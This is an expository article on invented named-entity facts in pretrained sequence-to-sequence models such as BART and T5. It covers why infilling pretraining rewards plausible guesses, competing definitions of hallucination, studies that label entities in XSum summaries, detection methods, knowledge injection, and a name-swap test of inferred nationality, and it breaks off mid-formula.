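# Invented facts about named entities in pretrained sequence-to-sequence models, and whether knowledge injection reduces them

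## Sequence-to-sequence models, invented facts and knowledge injection

Sequence-to-sequence models are neural networks that read one piece of text and write another, such as a summary of a news article or a reply in a conversation. Their writing is fluent but often contains false details about people, organisations and places. In 2019 researchers at Facebook AI gave their new model, BART, a news article about Anne Sacoolas and a traffic collision. The article describes her as having immunity "as a diplomat's wife", but BART's one-sentence summary describes her as a diplomat herself ("US diplomat Anne Sacoolas"). Someone who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect the error.

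In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) printed this summary among five samples and judged the model's output "generally factually accurate". They pointed out one mistake, in a different summary that credits a study of coral reefs to the journal Science without support from the article, but did not mention the mistake about Sacoolas's job.

Researchers call such errors hallucinations. Many of them concern named entities, meaning particular people, organisations, places, works or events that a text refers to by name. One proposed remedy is knowledge injection, which usually means training the model further on facts about entities and then checking what it writes. A drop in false statements after this training is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned more facts or may just be making fewer statements overall.

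### How an encoder-decoder model writes

A sequence-to-sequence model, also called an encoder-decoder, has two networks. The encoder reads the input and the decoder writes the output. Both work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers).

The encoder's main operation is self-attention. Each layer replaces the vector at every position with a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. In simplified form, if x_j is the vector at position j, the new vector at position i is

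y_i = Σ_j w_ij · x_j

where the weights w_ij depend on the vectors themselves, in a way that training adjusts. A position can draw on words to its left and to its right, so the vector for "Sacoolas" can take in "diplomat's wife" from anywhere in the article.

The decoder works in much the same way, except that each position can draw only on earlier output tokens. It also has a second attention step, cross-attention, which uses the encoder's final vectors. Its last layer computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the output and runs the decoder again, repeating this until it picks an end marker. For BART's summaries, Lewis and colleagues used beam search, keeping the five best partial sentences at each step. A simpler method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token every time. Both methods have to choose a token at each step, and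 neither checks it against a list of facts. If the input doesn't specify a detail, the model can fill it in only from the parameters that the encoder and decoder learned in training.

BART comes in two sizes, with six or twelve layers in each network. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced Google's T5 in the same month as BART. T5 takes text as input and produces text as output for every language task. To get a translation, for example, the user puts "translate English to German:" in front of the sentence. The baseline version has about 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers) and the largest has 11 billion. Both models learn in two stages. In pretraining, they learn from unlabelled text, which was 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web pages for BART and samples from about 750 gigabytes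 of cleaned web pages for T5. Fine-tuning then adapts them to one task with worked examples, such as articles paired with summaries.

Decoder-only models, which use a single network for both the prompt and the answer, dominate the field in 2025 and 2026. However, in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that encoder-decoder models of up to about 8 billion parameters were as good or better on various tasks after instruction tuning. Google still develops models with the older encoder-decoder design. It converted its decoder-only Gemma models into T5Gemma and then T5Gemma 2, which Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues describe in *T5Gemma 2* (2025). The largest T5Gemma 2 has about 7 billion parameters.

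### Text infilling, and why a plausible guess lowers the loss

BART and T5 learn by repairing damaged text. Raffel and colleagues illustrate T5's procedure with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." If "for", "inviting" and "last" are randomly selected, the encoder receives "Thank you (blank 1) me to your party (blank 2) week", where each blank is a special token. The decoder has to write "(blank 1) for inviting (blank 2) last", followed by a closing marker. T5's training hides 15% of the tokens this way.

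BART's version, which Lewis and colleagues named text infilling, hides 30% of the tokens, in spans whose lengths come from a Poisson distribution with a mean of three. Each span, whatever its length, is replaced by a single mask token, so the model also has to predict how many tokens are missing. Some spans have length zero, in which case the model should add nothing. The large BART also receives its sentences in shuffled order, and it outputs the whole repaired document, whereas T5 outputs only the missing parts. Lewis and colleagues compared several kinds of damage on small models and found that infilling gave the most consistent results, while shuffling sentences or rotating the document did badly when used alone.

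*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that a T5 model with no other pretraining has never seen an input without these special tokens and has never had to write an ordinary sentence. If such a model fails a plain question in a test of its knowledge, it may lack the fact, or the format may be unfamiliar.

During training, the loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true text. For a damaged input x and true output tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, it is

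L = −Σ_t ln p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x)

and training adjusts the parameters to make L smaller. With a single hidden word, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word.

In the sentence "Ruth Almond, a British novelist, died on Tuesday", which is about an imaginary person, the mask covers "novelist". (We treat each occupation as one token.) A model that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly over T5's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its loss is ln 32,000, or about 10.4. A second model has learned English but has no information about Almond. It has learned from thousands of similar sentences that an occupation belongs in the gap, and that one person in five is a politician and one in ten a novelist. It gives "novelist" a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. A third model has stored the fact and gives "novelist" a probability of 0.95,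 for a loss of 0.05.

Learning what sort of word fits lowers the loss from 10.4 to 2.3, nearly four fifths of the possible improvement. Only the rest depends on knowing Ruth Almond's occupation. Without that fact, the second model's probabilities are the best it can do, because the average loss over many such sentences is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies of the occupations. Moving probability to a phrase like "person of unknown profession" would raise the loss, since the training text almost always names a profession. When this model later has to write about Almond, greedy decoding picks "politician", and the finished sentence doesn't show that the model gave the word a probability of only 0.2. Similarly, when a birth year is hidden, the model lowers its loss by narrowing the candidates to believable decades, and it then produces a believable but wrong year.

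Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a general result of this kind. They link writing to a yes-or-no task: given a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors, say which are valid. Any language model can do duty as a classifier for this task, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. With V for the set of valid statements, the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

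error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. If a person's birthday never occurs in the training data, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the misclassification rate can approach one half. Since the ratio |V|/|E| is tiny, the bound on the error rate then approaches one. For facts that occur rarely, they recover an earlier result that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong just after pretraining.

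The proof assumes error-free training data, so a model can produce false output even without bad sources. The proof does not depend on next-word prediction, and there is no obvious reason why it should not also apply to models that fill gaps. A model can avoid false output by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting documents from an error-free training set, but neither approach matches the distribution of ordinary text, which is the objective of pretraining.

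BART's summaries offer weak evidence of the same mechanism. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) tries to repair summaries by replacing each invented entity with the correct one from the article. The repair could fail because the article didn't contain the correct entity. This problem was worst for BART and another pretrained model. The paper speculates that tendencies carried over from pretraining are the cause, which is consistent with the observation but not proven by it.

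### Unsupported by the source, or false in the world

A reader can check a summary against its source text and against the world. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, defined the terms that most later work on summaries uses. Under their definition, a summary contains a hallucination if the input document does not support some span of it. Paraphrase and sound inference do not count as hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that is not there. Sacoolas's diplomatic post is therefore an intrinsic hallucination, because BART took "diplomat" from the article and attached it to the wrong person. The journal Science is an extrinsic one.

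Neither term indicates whether a statement is true. Maynez and colleagues discuss an article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just picked to run for mayor of London. One model's summary begins "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid" and later mentions the 2016 election. The year is not in the article, so "2016" is an extrinsic hallucination, even though it is correct. "Zac Goldwin" is also an extrinsic hallucination, and no Conservative MP of that name exists. Maynez and colleagues call information that is absent from the document a factual hallucination if it is true, and a non-factual hallucination if it is false or cannot be verified.

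The gap between the two standards is wide. The articles came from the BBC, and each reference summary was the article's opening sentence, written by a journalist, which the dataset's makers had separated from the rest. Three annotators compared 500 of these sentences with the articles and agreed on at least one unsupported word in 76.9% of them. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' sentences were true and did not fact-check them. Most of the unsupported material came from outside the article, with 73.1% of the sentences containing an extrinsic hallucination and only 7.4% an intrinsic one. As an example of an intrinsic hallucination, they imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting the two, and a journalist who writes "President Obama" in the summary.

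So a test against the source alone would mark as faulty three quarters of what professional journalists wrote. The models are also fine-tuned on this data, and a model lowers its loss by producing the journalist's sentence, including names, dates and titles that could not have come from the article. If the model has stored such a fact in its weights, it can supply it. Otherwise it can only guess, as with Ruth Almond.

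Conversely, a summary can be faithful to its source but false, as when it repeats an article's mistake about someone's age.

Whether a true addition counts as a fault depends on taste or purpose. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true and improve the summary, but note that the field has no consensus. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also accepts that factual hallucinations can improve a summary, and adds that few researchers had tried to evaluate them. Knowledge injection is meant to make a model write true things that are not in its input, so a strict source-based test would count every success as an error. Evaluations of knowledge injection therefore have to judge whether the output is true of the world, and treat support from the source as a separate question.

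The terms also vary in meaning across papers. Kalai and colleagues use "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the user's prompt and "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. The year 2016 in the Goldsmith summary is an extrinsic hallucination under Maynez's definition but not a hallucination under Kalai's. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the annotators used.

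### Putting facts into the weights, or supplying them as text

Continued pre-training means training a pretrained model further on unlabelled text, before any fine-tuning for a task. The training objective may stay the same, even though the text is new. Knowledge injection is any method meant to put chosen facts into a model, and a common one is continued pre-training on text that contains those facts.

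In the earlier example, injection would add sentences that pair Ruth Almond with "novelist" until the probability rises from 0.1 towards 0.95. But the model also learns the form of the added sentences. If they all give a name followed by a nationality and an occupation, the model can lower its loss further by learning to expect that pattern after any name, including names for which it has no facts. It could then become more likely to describe any named person, and some of those descriptions would be guesses.

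More training does not by itself give a model more knowledge, as the T5Gemma models show. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) describes the first of them, which started from the weights of a decoder-only Gemma 2 model. Its developers made the encoder's attention bidirectional, added cross-attention to the decoder, and trained the result further. For T5Gemma 2, Zhang and colleagues started from Gemma 3 and trained on about 2 trillion tokens of general text and images, much of it by restoring masked spans. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 65.7 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the model made from it scored 53.1. At the 1-billion size, the score fell from 39.8 to 29.0. Scores on Natural Questions, which collects real search queries, fell less, from 20.2 to 17.2 and from 9.6 to 8.9. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters in each half, gained half a point or less on both tests.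 On DROP, where the answer has to come from a passage in the input, the converted models did better, with 66.7 against 60.3 at the 4-billion size.

The architecture changed along with the training, so we cannot attribute the loss of trivia knowledge to the training alone. Still, two of the three conversions produced a model that was better at reading a passage and worse at answering trivia.

Retrieval, by contrast, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A search component looks up a passage about the entity at the time of writing and adds it to the model's input. An editor can correct a fact by correcting the document, and a reader can check the answer against the passage. Xu, Namazifar and colleagues (2023), whose *KILM* method trains BART on short Wikipedia descriptions of entities, note that a model falls back on its own weights when it has no retrieved information. They regard knowledge-focused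 pretraining as a complement to retrieval. That seems fair, because retrieval doesn't change what the model would write unaided, and injection aims to.

A test of knowledge injection must withhold any passage containing the answer, because a correct reply may otherwise come from the passage. Evaluators usually rely on closed-book question answering, in which the model answers factual questions from its weights alone.

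### Telling accuracy from caution

Suppose a model writes short descriptions of a group of people. An annotator finds 100 checkable claims in the descriptions, and 50 of them are true. The precision of the model's claims, the share that are true, is 50%.

A second model receives the same prompts but leaves out 30 of those claims, 25 false and 5 true. Of the 70 claims it makes, 45 are true, so its precision is 64%, although it has learned no new facts about anyone. A third model makes all 100 claims but corrects 15 of the false ones, for a precision of 65%.

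| Model | Claims | True | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Second, drops 30 claims | 70 | 45 | 25 | 64% |
| Third, corrects 15 claims | 100 | 65 | 35 | 65% |

The second and third models have nearly the same precision, but the third, which learned something, makes 65 true claims, while the second, which learned nothing, makes 45. The third also makes more false claims, 35 against 25. A study that reports only the number of false claims, or only precision, therefore cannot show that knowledge injection added any knowledge.

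The second model's precision rose because the claims it omitted were false more often than average. Had it dropped 30 claims at random, it would have lost about 15 true and 15 false ones, and its precision would have stayed at 50%. A model might omit the right claims by avoiding the kinds it usually gets wrong, such as exact dates, and keeping to nationalities. An editor who must not print a falsehood about a living person may well prefer the second model to the third. But omitting claims doesn't add knowledge, and somebody who wants the model to answer questions will find it slightly worse than the original.

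Counting true claims can also mislead, because a cautious model can raise its count by being vague. Suppose a fourth model replaces 15 of the first model's wrong birth years with the right decades, writing "born in the 1960s" instead of "born in 1961" for somebody born in 1964. It makes 100 claims, 65 of them true, and matches the third model in every column of the table. If the first model's wrong years already fell in the right decades, the fourth may have learned nothing. To detect this, an evaluator has to fix the level of detail as well as the number of claims, by asking every model the same questions and requiring, say, a year.

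Accuracy on fixed questions has the opposite bias to precision, because it favours models that guess. Kalai and colleagues observe that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. In their comparison, a model that always guesses when unsure scores higher than an otherwise similar one that admits its uncertainty and never hallucinates. An increase in accuracy can thus come from answering more often, just as an increase in precision can come from answering less often.

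Some of those guesses will be right. A model that answered "politician" for everybody in the Ruth Almond example would be correct one time in five without any information about the individuals. Researchers should credit correct answers to injected facts only if the model scores higher than it would by guessing from the frequencies alone.

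## Invented names, dates and titles in BART's news summaries

The five summaries that Lewis and colleagues printed are too few to show how often BART gets entities wrong. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022) labelled by hand every named entity in 800 BART summaries. They drew the articles at random from the test portion of XSum, the collection of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues had also used. BART had learned to write these summaries from XSum's training portion, about 204,000 other articles, each paired with a journalist's one-sentence summary.

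### Labelling 2,838 entities

Software picked out the entities, which here include dates and numbers as well as names, and the annotators (two of the authors and three graduate students) added any it missed. For each entity, they checked whether the article alone established it in the context where the summary used it. If it didn't, they searched Wikipedia and Google. They labeled an entity factual if the search confirmed it, non-factual if the search didn't, and intrinsic if the summary misused something from the article, such as a number that belonged to a different event. These labels match Maynez and colleagues' terms.

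Some entities contain several pieces of information, and the annotators judged each piece separately. One article about asylum seekers mentions a "Mr Juncker" who addressed the European Parliament. BART's summary begins "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article gives the surname but not the first name or the office. Both additions are correct, so they are factual hallucinations.

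In a summary about the anniversary of a siege in Sydney, BART wrongly placed the siege at "the Waverley cafe" instead of the Lindt Cafe. In another summary, it wrote that a man from Swansea died in the collapse of "the Swansea Bay Power Station", although Swansea was only his home town. Correct details are also labelled as hallucinations if the article does not state them. For example, when an article placed a wedding in "Mazan, Provence", the word "France" in the summary was labelled a factual hallucination.

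| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Not in the article, but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Not in the article, and false or unconfirmable | 421 | 14.8% |
| Distortion of the article | 55 | 1.9% |

About five entities in six were true, and some of the unconfirmable ones may have been true as well. Cao and colleagues write that more than half of the hallucinated entities are factual. That holds for the entities BART added that weren't in the article (441 of 862), but the share drops to 48% if the 55 distortions also count as hallucinations.

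The annotators mostly agreed with each other, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.809 on a subset of 800 entities. Kappa is (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P is the observed rate of agreement and P_e is the rate expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The rate averages one in two but differs greatly between types of entity. Cao and colleagues report each type's share of the true and the false additions, and the last column below combines those shares with the totals of 441 and 421.

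| Type of entity | Share of true additions | Share of false or unconfirmable additions | Additions of this type that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 33.2% | 20.3% | about 63% |
| Country, state or city | 21.8% | 8.5% | about 73% |
| Organisation | 18.4% | 7.9% | about 71% |
| Date | 9.1% | 31.7% | about 23% |
| Number | 3.6% | 13.0% | about 23% |

One would expect roughly this from a model that guesses, because a news story often leaves only a few plausible countries or organisations but many plausible dates.

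### Entity-overlap measures

Hand-labelling is slow, and Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, proposed an automatic substitute, which they call precision-source:

prec_s = N(h ∩ s) / N(h)

Here N(h) is the number of named entities in the generated summary, and N(h ∩ s) is the number of those that match something in the source article. A name of several words matches if any part of it, other than a word like "the", occurs in the article, so "Barack Obama" matches an article that mentions only "Obama". Two other measures compare the summary with the journalist's sentence. Precision-target is the share of the summary's entities that also occur in that sentence, and recall-target is the share of the sentence's entities that the summary includes.

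Precision-source counts true additions as errors because it checks entities only against the article. In an example from the 2021 preprint by Cao, Dong and Cheung, BART summarised a story about a chameleon abandoned in Marl Park and correctly wrote that the park was in Cardiff, although the article didn't name the city. The measure treats "Cardiff" the same as the "UK" in one of Nan and colleagues' examples, where BART wrongly added British coffee drinkers to a study of Italians and Dutch people. Only 79.3% of the entities in XSum's own reference summaries match the article, so the measure would count about a fifth of them as errors. In CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset whose summaries stay closer to the text, 96.6% match.

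Nan and colleagues also leave dates, times and numbers out of the measure, because the same date can be written in many ways. Dates and numbers make up about 45% of the false additions that Cao and colleagues counted.

Nan and colleagues suspected that BART learned to invent entities because some of its training sentences contained unsupported ones. They removed every XSum training pair whose reference sentence had an entity with no match in the article, about a third of the data, and fine-tuned BART on the rest. Precision-source rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, while ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the reference, fell only from 45.6 to 45.4. However, they applied the same filter to the test set, which left only articles whose reference sentences added no outside names. The results therefore don't show how many true additions were lost by filtering the training data.

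A model can also score well on such measures by copying. Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control*, found that BART with no training in summarisation had an entity precision of 92.6% on XSum, because it tended to copy from the article. Its summaries were poor. After ordinary fine-tuning the figure was 54.1%. (Nan and colleagues' 93.6% for fine-tuned BART comes from their filtered articles, so the two numbers don't share a scale.)

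Zhang and colleagues' remedy puts a tag in front of each training article to record whether the reference sentence has low, medium or high entity precision. When the model writes summaries, it always receives the "high" tag. This raised entity precision from 54.1% to 59.4%, and in a human check of 50 articles the share of fully faithful summaries rose from 15% to 28%. The model named almost the same number of entities per summary as before, so naming fewer entities doesn't explain the improvement. But the improvement doesn't require new knowledge of the world either, since the model can take more of its names from the article.

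### Comparing the probabilities with and without the article

To separate true additions from false ones, Cao and colleagues turned to the probabilities that language models assign to an entity. Take an entity with tokens e_1 to e_n, in a summary whose remaining words are c, written about an article S. The prior probability comes from a model that sees only the rest of the summary, and the posterior from a model that sees the article as well:

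p_prior = Π_t P(e_t | e_1, …, e_(t−1), c)

p_post = Π_t P(e_t | e_1, …, e_(t−1), c, S)

The prior comes from the pretrained large BART, without fine-tuning, filling a gap in the summary. The posterior comes from another copy, fine-tuned on XSum to restore one masked entity in the journalist's sentence, given the article. Both models see the words on either side of the gap, which mostly removes the uncertainty about what to mention next that would affect an ordinary summariser's probability.

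The idea is that reading the article should do little to make a mistaken entity more probable. The averages in the 2021 preprint fit this, with a mean posterior probability of 0.763 for entities that the article supports, 0.599 for true additions and 0.133 for false ones.

The detector uses two nearest-neighbour classifiers, one to predict whether the article supports an entity and the other to predict whether the entity is true. Each hand-labelled entity becomes a point whose coordinates are its prior, its posterior, and a 1 or 0 for whether it occurs in the article. For a new entity, each classifier finds the 30 closest labelled points and takes the majority label. Cao and colleagues tested both classifiers on a held-out 30% of their data and compared them with a word-overlap baseline, which labels any entity missing from the article as both unsupported and false.

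| Method | Accuracy: supported or not | Accuracy: true or not | Macro F1: true or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 92.9% | 81.3% | 74.2 |
| Cao and colleagues' detector | 92.9% | 91.0% | 81.8 |

Macro F1 averages the scores for the true and false classes, so the rarer false entities carry equal weight. The probabilities add nothing to a simple text search for judging whether the article supports an entity, but they help in judging whether the entity is true. On that task, the best of the four other baselines reached 85.8%.

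Cao and colleagues left the 55 distortions out of this experiment, and about 85% of the remaining labelled entities are true. Calling every entity true would therefore score about 85%, which is better than word overlap and only about six points below the detector's 91%. When the detector had to sort entities into three classes (supported, true addition, false addition), it caught only 56% of the false additions, and 71% of the entities it flagged as false were false. The prior matters less than the method's logic suggests. Removing it lowers the F1 score from 81.8 to 80.1, whereas removing the posterior lowers it to 70.3.

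Cao and colleagues then used the detector to train BART, with a penalty for each entity it classed as false. The share of entities rated true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and the share rated true but absent from the article rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. If these ratings are right, BART became more accurate without simply copying more from the article, but they came from the same detector that supplied the penalties. Two separate measures of support from the article rose less than the share rated true, from 25.9 to 26.5 and from 34.6 to 37.3.

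### Where BART learned the true additions

BART might have learned Juncker's office during pretraining, or from other BBC articles in XSum's training portion. To find out, Cao and colleagues trained a second gap-filling model on CNN/DailyMail and compared the two posteriors for each true addition:

σ(e) = log [ P_XSum(e) / P_CNN/DailyMail(e) ]

Many true additions had a high probability under the XSum model and a very low one under the CNN/DailyMail model. For each true addition, Cao and colleagues also retrieved the ten most similar training articles from each dataset and counted how often the entity appeared in them. Entities with σ of 5 or more appeared an average of 2.19 times in the XSum articles and 0.77 times in the CNN/DailyMail articles. For entities with σ of 0 or less, the averages were 2.85 and 2.46. They conclude that the knowledge behind many true additions came from XSum.

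The counts are better evidence for this than the probabilities. CNN/DailyMail's summaries rarely contain a name that is missing from the article, so a model trained on them learns to fill gaps by copying from the article. It could give "Jean-Claude" a low probability even if its weights stored the fact. The counts don't have this problem, but they show only that XSum could have taught BART these facts. Both models started from the same pretrained BART, and no experiment tested a model without pretraining.

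PEGASUS is an encoder-decoder pretrained on much more text than BART. After both models had trained on the same 50,000 clean XSum examples, the detector rated 91.8% of BART's entities as true and 84.8% of PEGASUS's. This comparison gives no evidence that more pretraining text reduces inventions, but the models differ in other ways, so the amount of text may not be the reason for the gap.

### The captain's first name

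A probe by Zhang and colleagues shows how a false name can arise. A report on Scottish football refers to the "Saints captain" Anderson, who said an opponent named Kiernan had punched him. The fine-tuned BART generated the names Gary Anderson and John Kiernan, but the players were Steven Anderson and Rob Kiernan.

Zhang and colleagues had BART, without fine-tuning, predict a masked first name in front of "Anderson". From the opening sentence alone, its top five guesses were Paul, Mark, Tom, James and Ryan. From the whole article, they were Craig, Gary, "Kier", Steven (the correct name) and "Anderson". The article moved the guesses towards well-known athletes; Zhang and colleagues mention the hockey player Craig Anderson and the footballer Gary Anderson.

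Zhang and colleagues argue that Steven Anderson appears much less often in the pretraining text than his namesakes, so BART replaced a rare name with a more common one. The Ruth Almond example shows the same pattern with occupations instead of first names. This explanation is plausible, but they did not count the names in BART's pretraining data, and they describe only one article. The first list could also just reflect which first names are common in English.

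Nan and colleagues' precision-source would miss this error altogether. Since "Anderson" occurs in the article, "Gary Anderson" counts as a match.

### Whether true additions are errors

Nan and colleagues define a factually consistent summary as one that contains only statements a reader can derive from the source, and Zhang and colleagues take the same view. This definition is practical because anyone with the article can check the summary without searching elsewhere. It also matters because readers tend to take a summary as an account of the article, and will attribute to the article whatever the model added.

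Cao and colleagues reply that many additions supply background readers need. Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) make the same case in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, based on how journalists write summaries. In their example, a fire has broken out at a firm called Plasgran in Wimblington. The journalist's summary mentions a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire, which tells far more people what happened and where, although neither detail appears in the article. Dong and colleagues found that 59.9% of the places in XSum's reference sentences are missing from the articles, and that 31.6% of these missing places are one step away in Wikidata, a public database of facts, from something the article mentions.

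Their system tries to supply such facts. T5 writes a summary, a program masks the entities in it, and a second model with access to a store of Wikidata facts fills the gaps. For the Plasgran fire, the second model changed T5's "Oxfordshire" to "Cambridgeshire". Among XSum articles whose reference summary contains an entity not found in the article, the share of places matching the reference rose from 68.7% to 73.4%. Agreement with the source article fell slightly over the whole test set, from 73.9% to 73.2%, so the system would have scored worse on a strict measure of overlap with the source.

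Human judges slightly preferred the revised entities, choosing them in 26.7% of cases and the originals in 22.3%. But the revisions made names of people and organisations worse, even though the model had access to a database of facts. Among organisations not mentioned in the article, the share that was correct fell from 66.8% to 50.1%.

*FaithBench* (2024) is a test set of summaries by modern language models. It labels unsupported content "benign" if it is true or reasonable and a reader would accept or welcome it, "unwanted" if not, and "questionable" if people disagree.

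The case for including true background depends on how often the additions are true. It seems right in principle, since few readers would be better off without "Cambridgeshire". But BART makes roughly one false addition for every true one, and readers can't tell them apart, so an editor who publishes its summaries unchecked would do well to apply the strict rule, especially to dates. A different rule would suit a model whose additions were right 95% of the time.

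### How well detection works now

Recent hallucination detectors mostly deal with text from larger, decoder-only models, often with no source article to check it against. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, built a test set called HalluEntity from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 units and labelled 15% of them as hallucinated. They call these units entities, using the term broadly enough to include phrases such as "strategic thinking".

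They used 17 open models to compute five uncertainty scores for each unit. With Llama 3 8B, plain token probability had an AUROC of 0.57. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false unit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best method, Focus, reached 0.78. It scores only keywords, adjusts for how rare a word is, and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words. Even at its best threshold, only 38% of the units Focus flagged were false, partly because correct names often get high uncertainty scores. None of the 17 models had generated the biographies, which may have made their probabilities less informative.

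Reference text helps detect invented details. *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) breaks each sentence into small facts and checks each one against a reference. If the reference says that a mushroom grows in China and the answer says "northern China", the method accepts "China" and flags only "northern". On HalluEntity, it beat the strongest earlier detector by 15.3 points of AUPRC, a measure of how well a detector catches false details without flagging true ones.

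Finding exactly which words are false remains hard. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested seven detectors on 6,461 texts, including HalluEntity and nearly 2,000 of the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. The best overall F1 for marking the false words was 0.518, where 1 is perfect. On the biographies, GPT-5-mini did best with 0.525. Detectors fine-tuned on one dataset scored up to 0.865 on that dataset but much lower on others. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) likewise reports that models are moderately good at noticing factual errors but much weaker at locating and correcting them.

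In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), models detected wrong entities more reliably than false relations or wholly invented sentences, though accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points when the text was a summary of a dialogue. Such figures don't transfer easily between benchmarks, which define and measure hallucination in substantially different ways (*Mycelium*, 2026).

Another approach is to detect invented entities from the model's internal state as it writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a probe, a small classifier, on the vectors inside Llama 3.3 70B. The probe estimates the probability that each token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. Claude 4 Sonnet provided the labels using web search, and agreed with a human annotator on 84% of 50 entities. The best version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.90 on long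 answers, against 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. That version caught about 72% of the invented entities while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct ones.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model mid-answer and substitute "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama attempted about 80% of a set of short factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With it, Llama answered fewer questions, and a larger share of its answers were right. But reducing false answers by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct ones.

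## BART inferring nationality from a person's name

The false first name that BART gave the Saints captain Anderson was a single case, and nobody varied the article to find the cause. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled test for nationality in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* They changed a person's name, left the rest of the article alone and checked whether the summary changed. In one of their examples, the article introduces Jung Lee as a French writer born in Paris, but BART's summary calls Lee "one of South Korea's best-known writers".

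### The swap test

Ladhak and colleagues selected over nine thousand people of fifteen nationalities from Wikipedia's lists and kept the opening paragraph of each person's biography, which gives their full name and nationality. They replaced the name with that of someone from another country and changed nothing else. For each pair of countries, they sampled 400 altered biographies and had BART and PEGASUS, both fine-tuned on XSum, summarise them.

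One biography describes Antoine Richard, a former athlete from France who won the French 100 metres title five times. After the researchers changed the name to Naoki Tsukahara, BART wrote that Tsukahara "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The biography mentions neither a birthplace nor parents. BART kept the word "French" but used it to describe an invented mother.

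A summary counts as an error if it gives the nationality that goes with the new name instead of the one in the biography.

| Origin of the new name | Errors, BART | Errors, PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| The Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% |

PEGASUS copies much more of its wording. The fragments it takes from the article average about 8.5 tokens, against 2 for BART.

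The regional averages hide large differences between countries. Averaged over biographies from the other thirteen countries in the published results, the error rate was 35% for Korean names and 33% for Japanese and Vietnamese ones. Chinese names, at 16%, caused slightly fewer errors than French names, at 18%. For Cuban and Tanzanian names the rate was practically zero. (The regional averages are a little lower because they include pairs in which both names come from the same country, where no error is possible.)

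BART may have guessed nationalities from Cuban names despite the zeros, because the counting rule would have missed a Cuban name described as "Spanish" or "Mexican". The test therefore detects guesses best when a name points to a single country. Ladhak and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the high Asian rates, since Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese are each tied to one country, or nearly so, whereas Swahili is a national language of both Kenya and Tanzania. They also suggest that the pretraining text may describe Asian people in stereotyped ways, or that some groups of names may be easier to recognise from their spelling. They did not test these explanations.

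The error rate depends on the biography as well as the name. European names led to errors in 21% of summaries when the biography was of an Asian or African person, but in only 6% when it was of a European or American. With French names in Japanese biographies, the rate reached 51%. Ladhak and colleagues don't explain this difference, and the strength of each name's associations alone would not predict it.

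### Probing the pretrained models

Ladhak and colleagues tested whether the associations existed before fine-tuning by giving the pretrained models the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of [MASK]" and comparing the scores of all possible countries. An answer was correct if the person's real country scored highest. BART was right for 71% of Asian names, 55% of European, 35% of African and 14% of American ones. PEGASUS was less accurate for every region, with 44% for Asian names and 19% for European.

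They then compared the countries' rankings on the probe and on the swap test, using Spearman's rank correlation. For n countries without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

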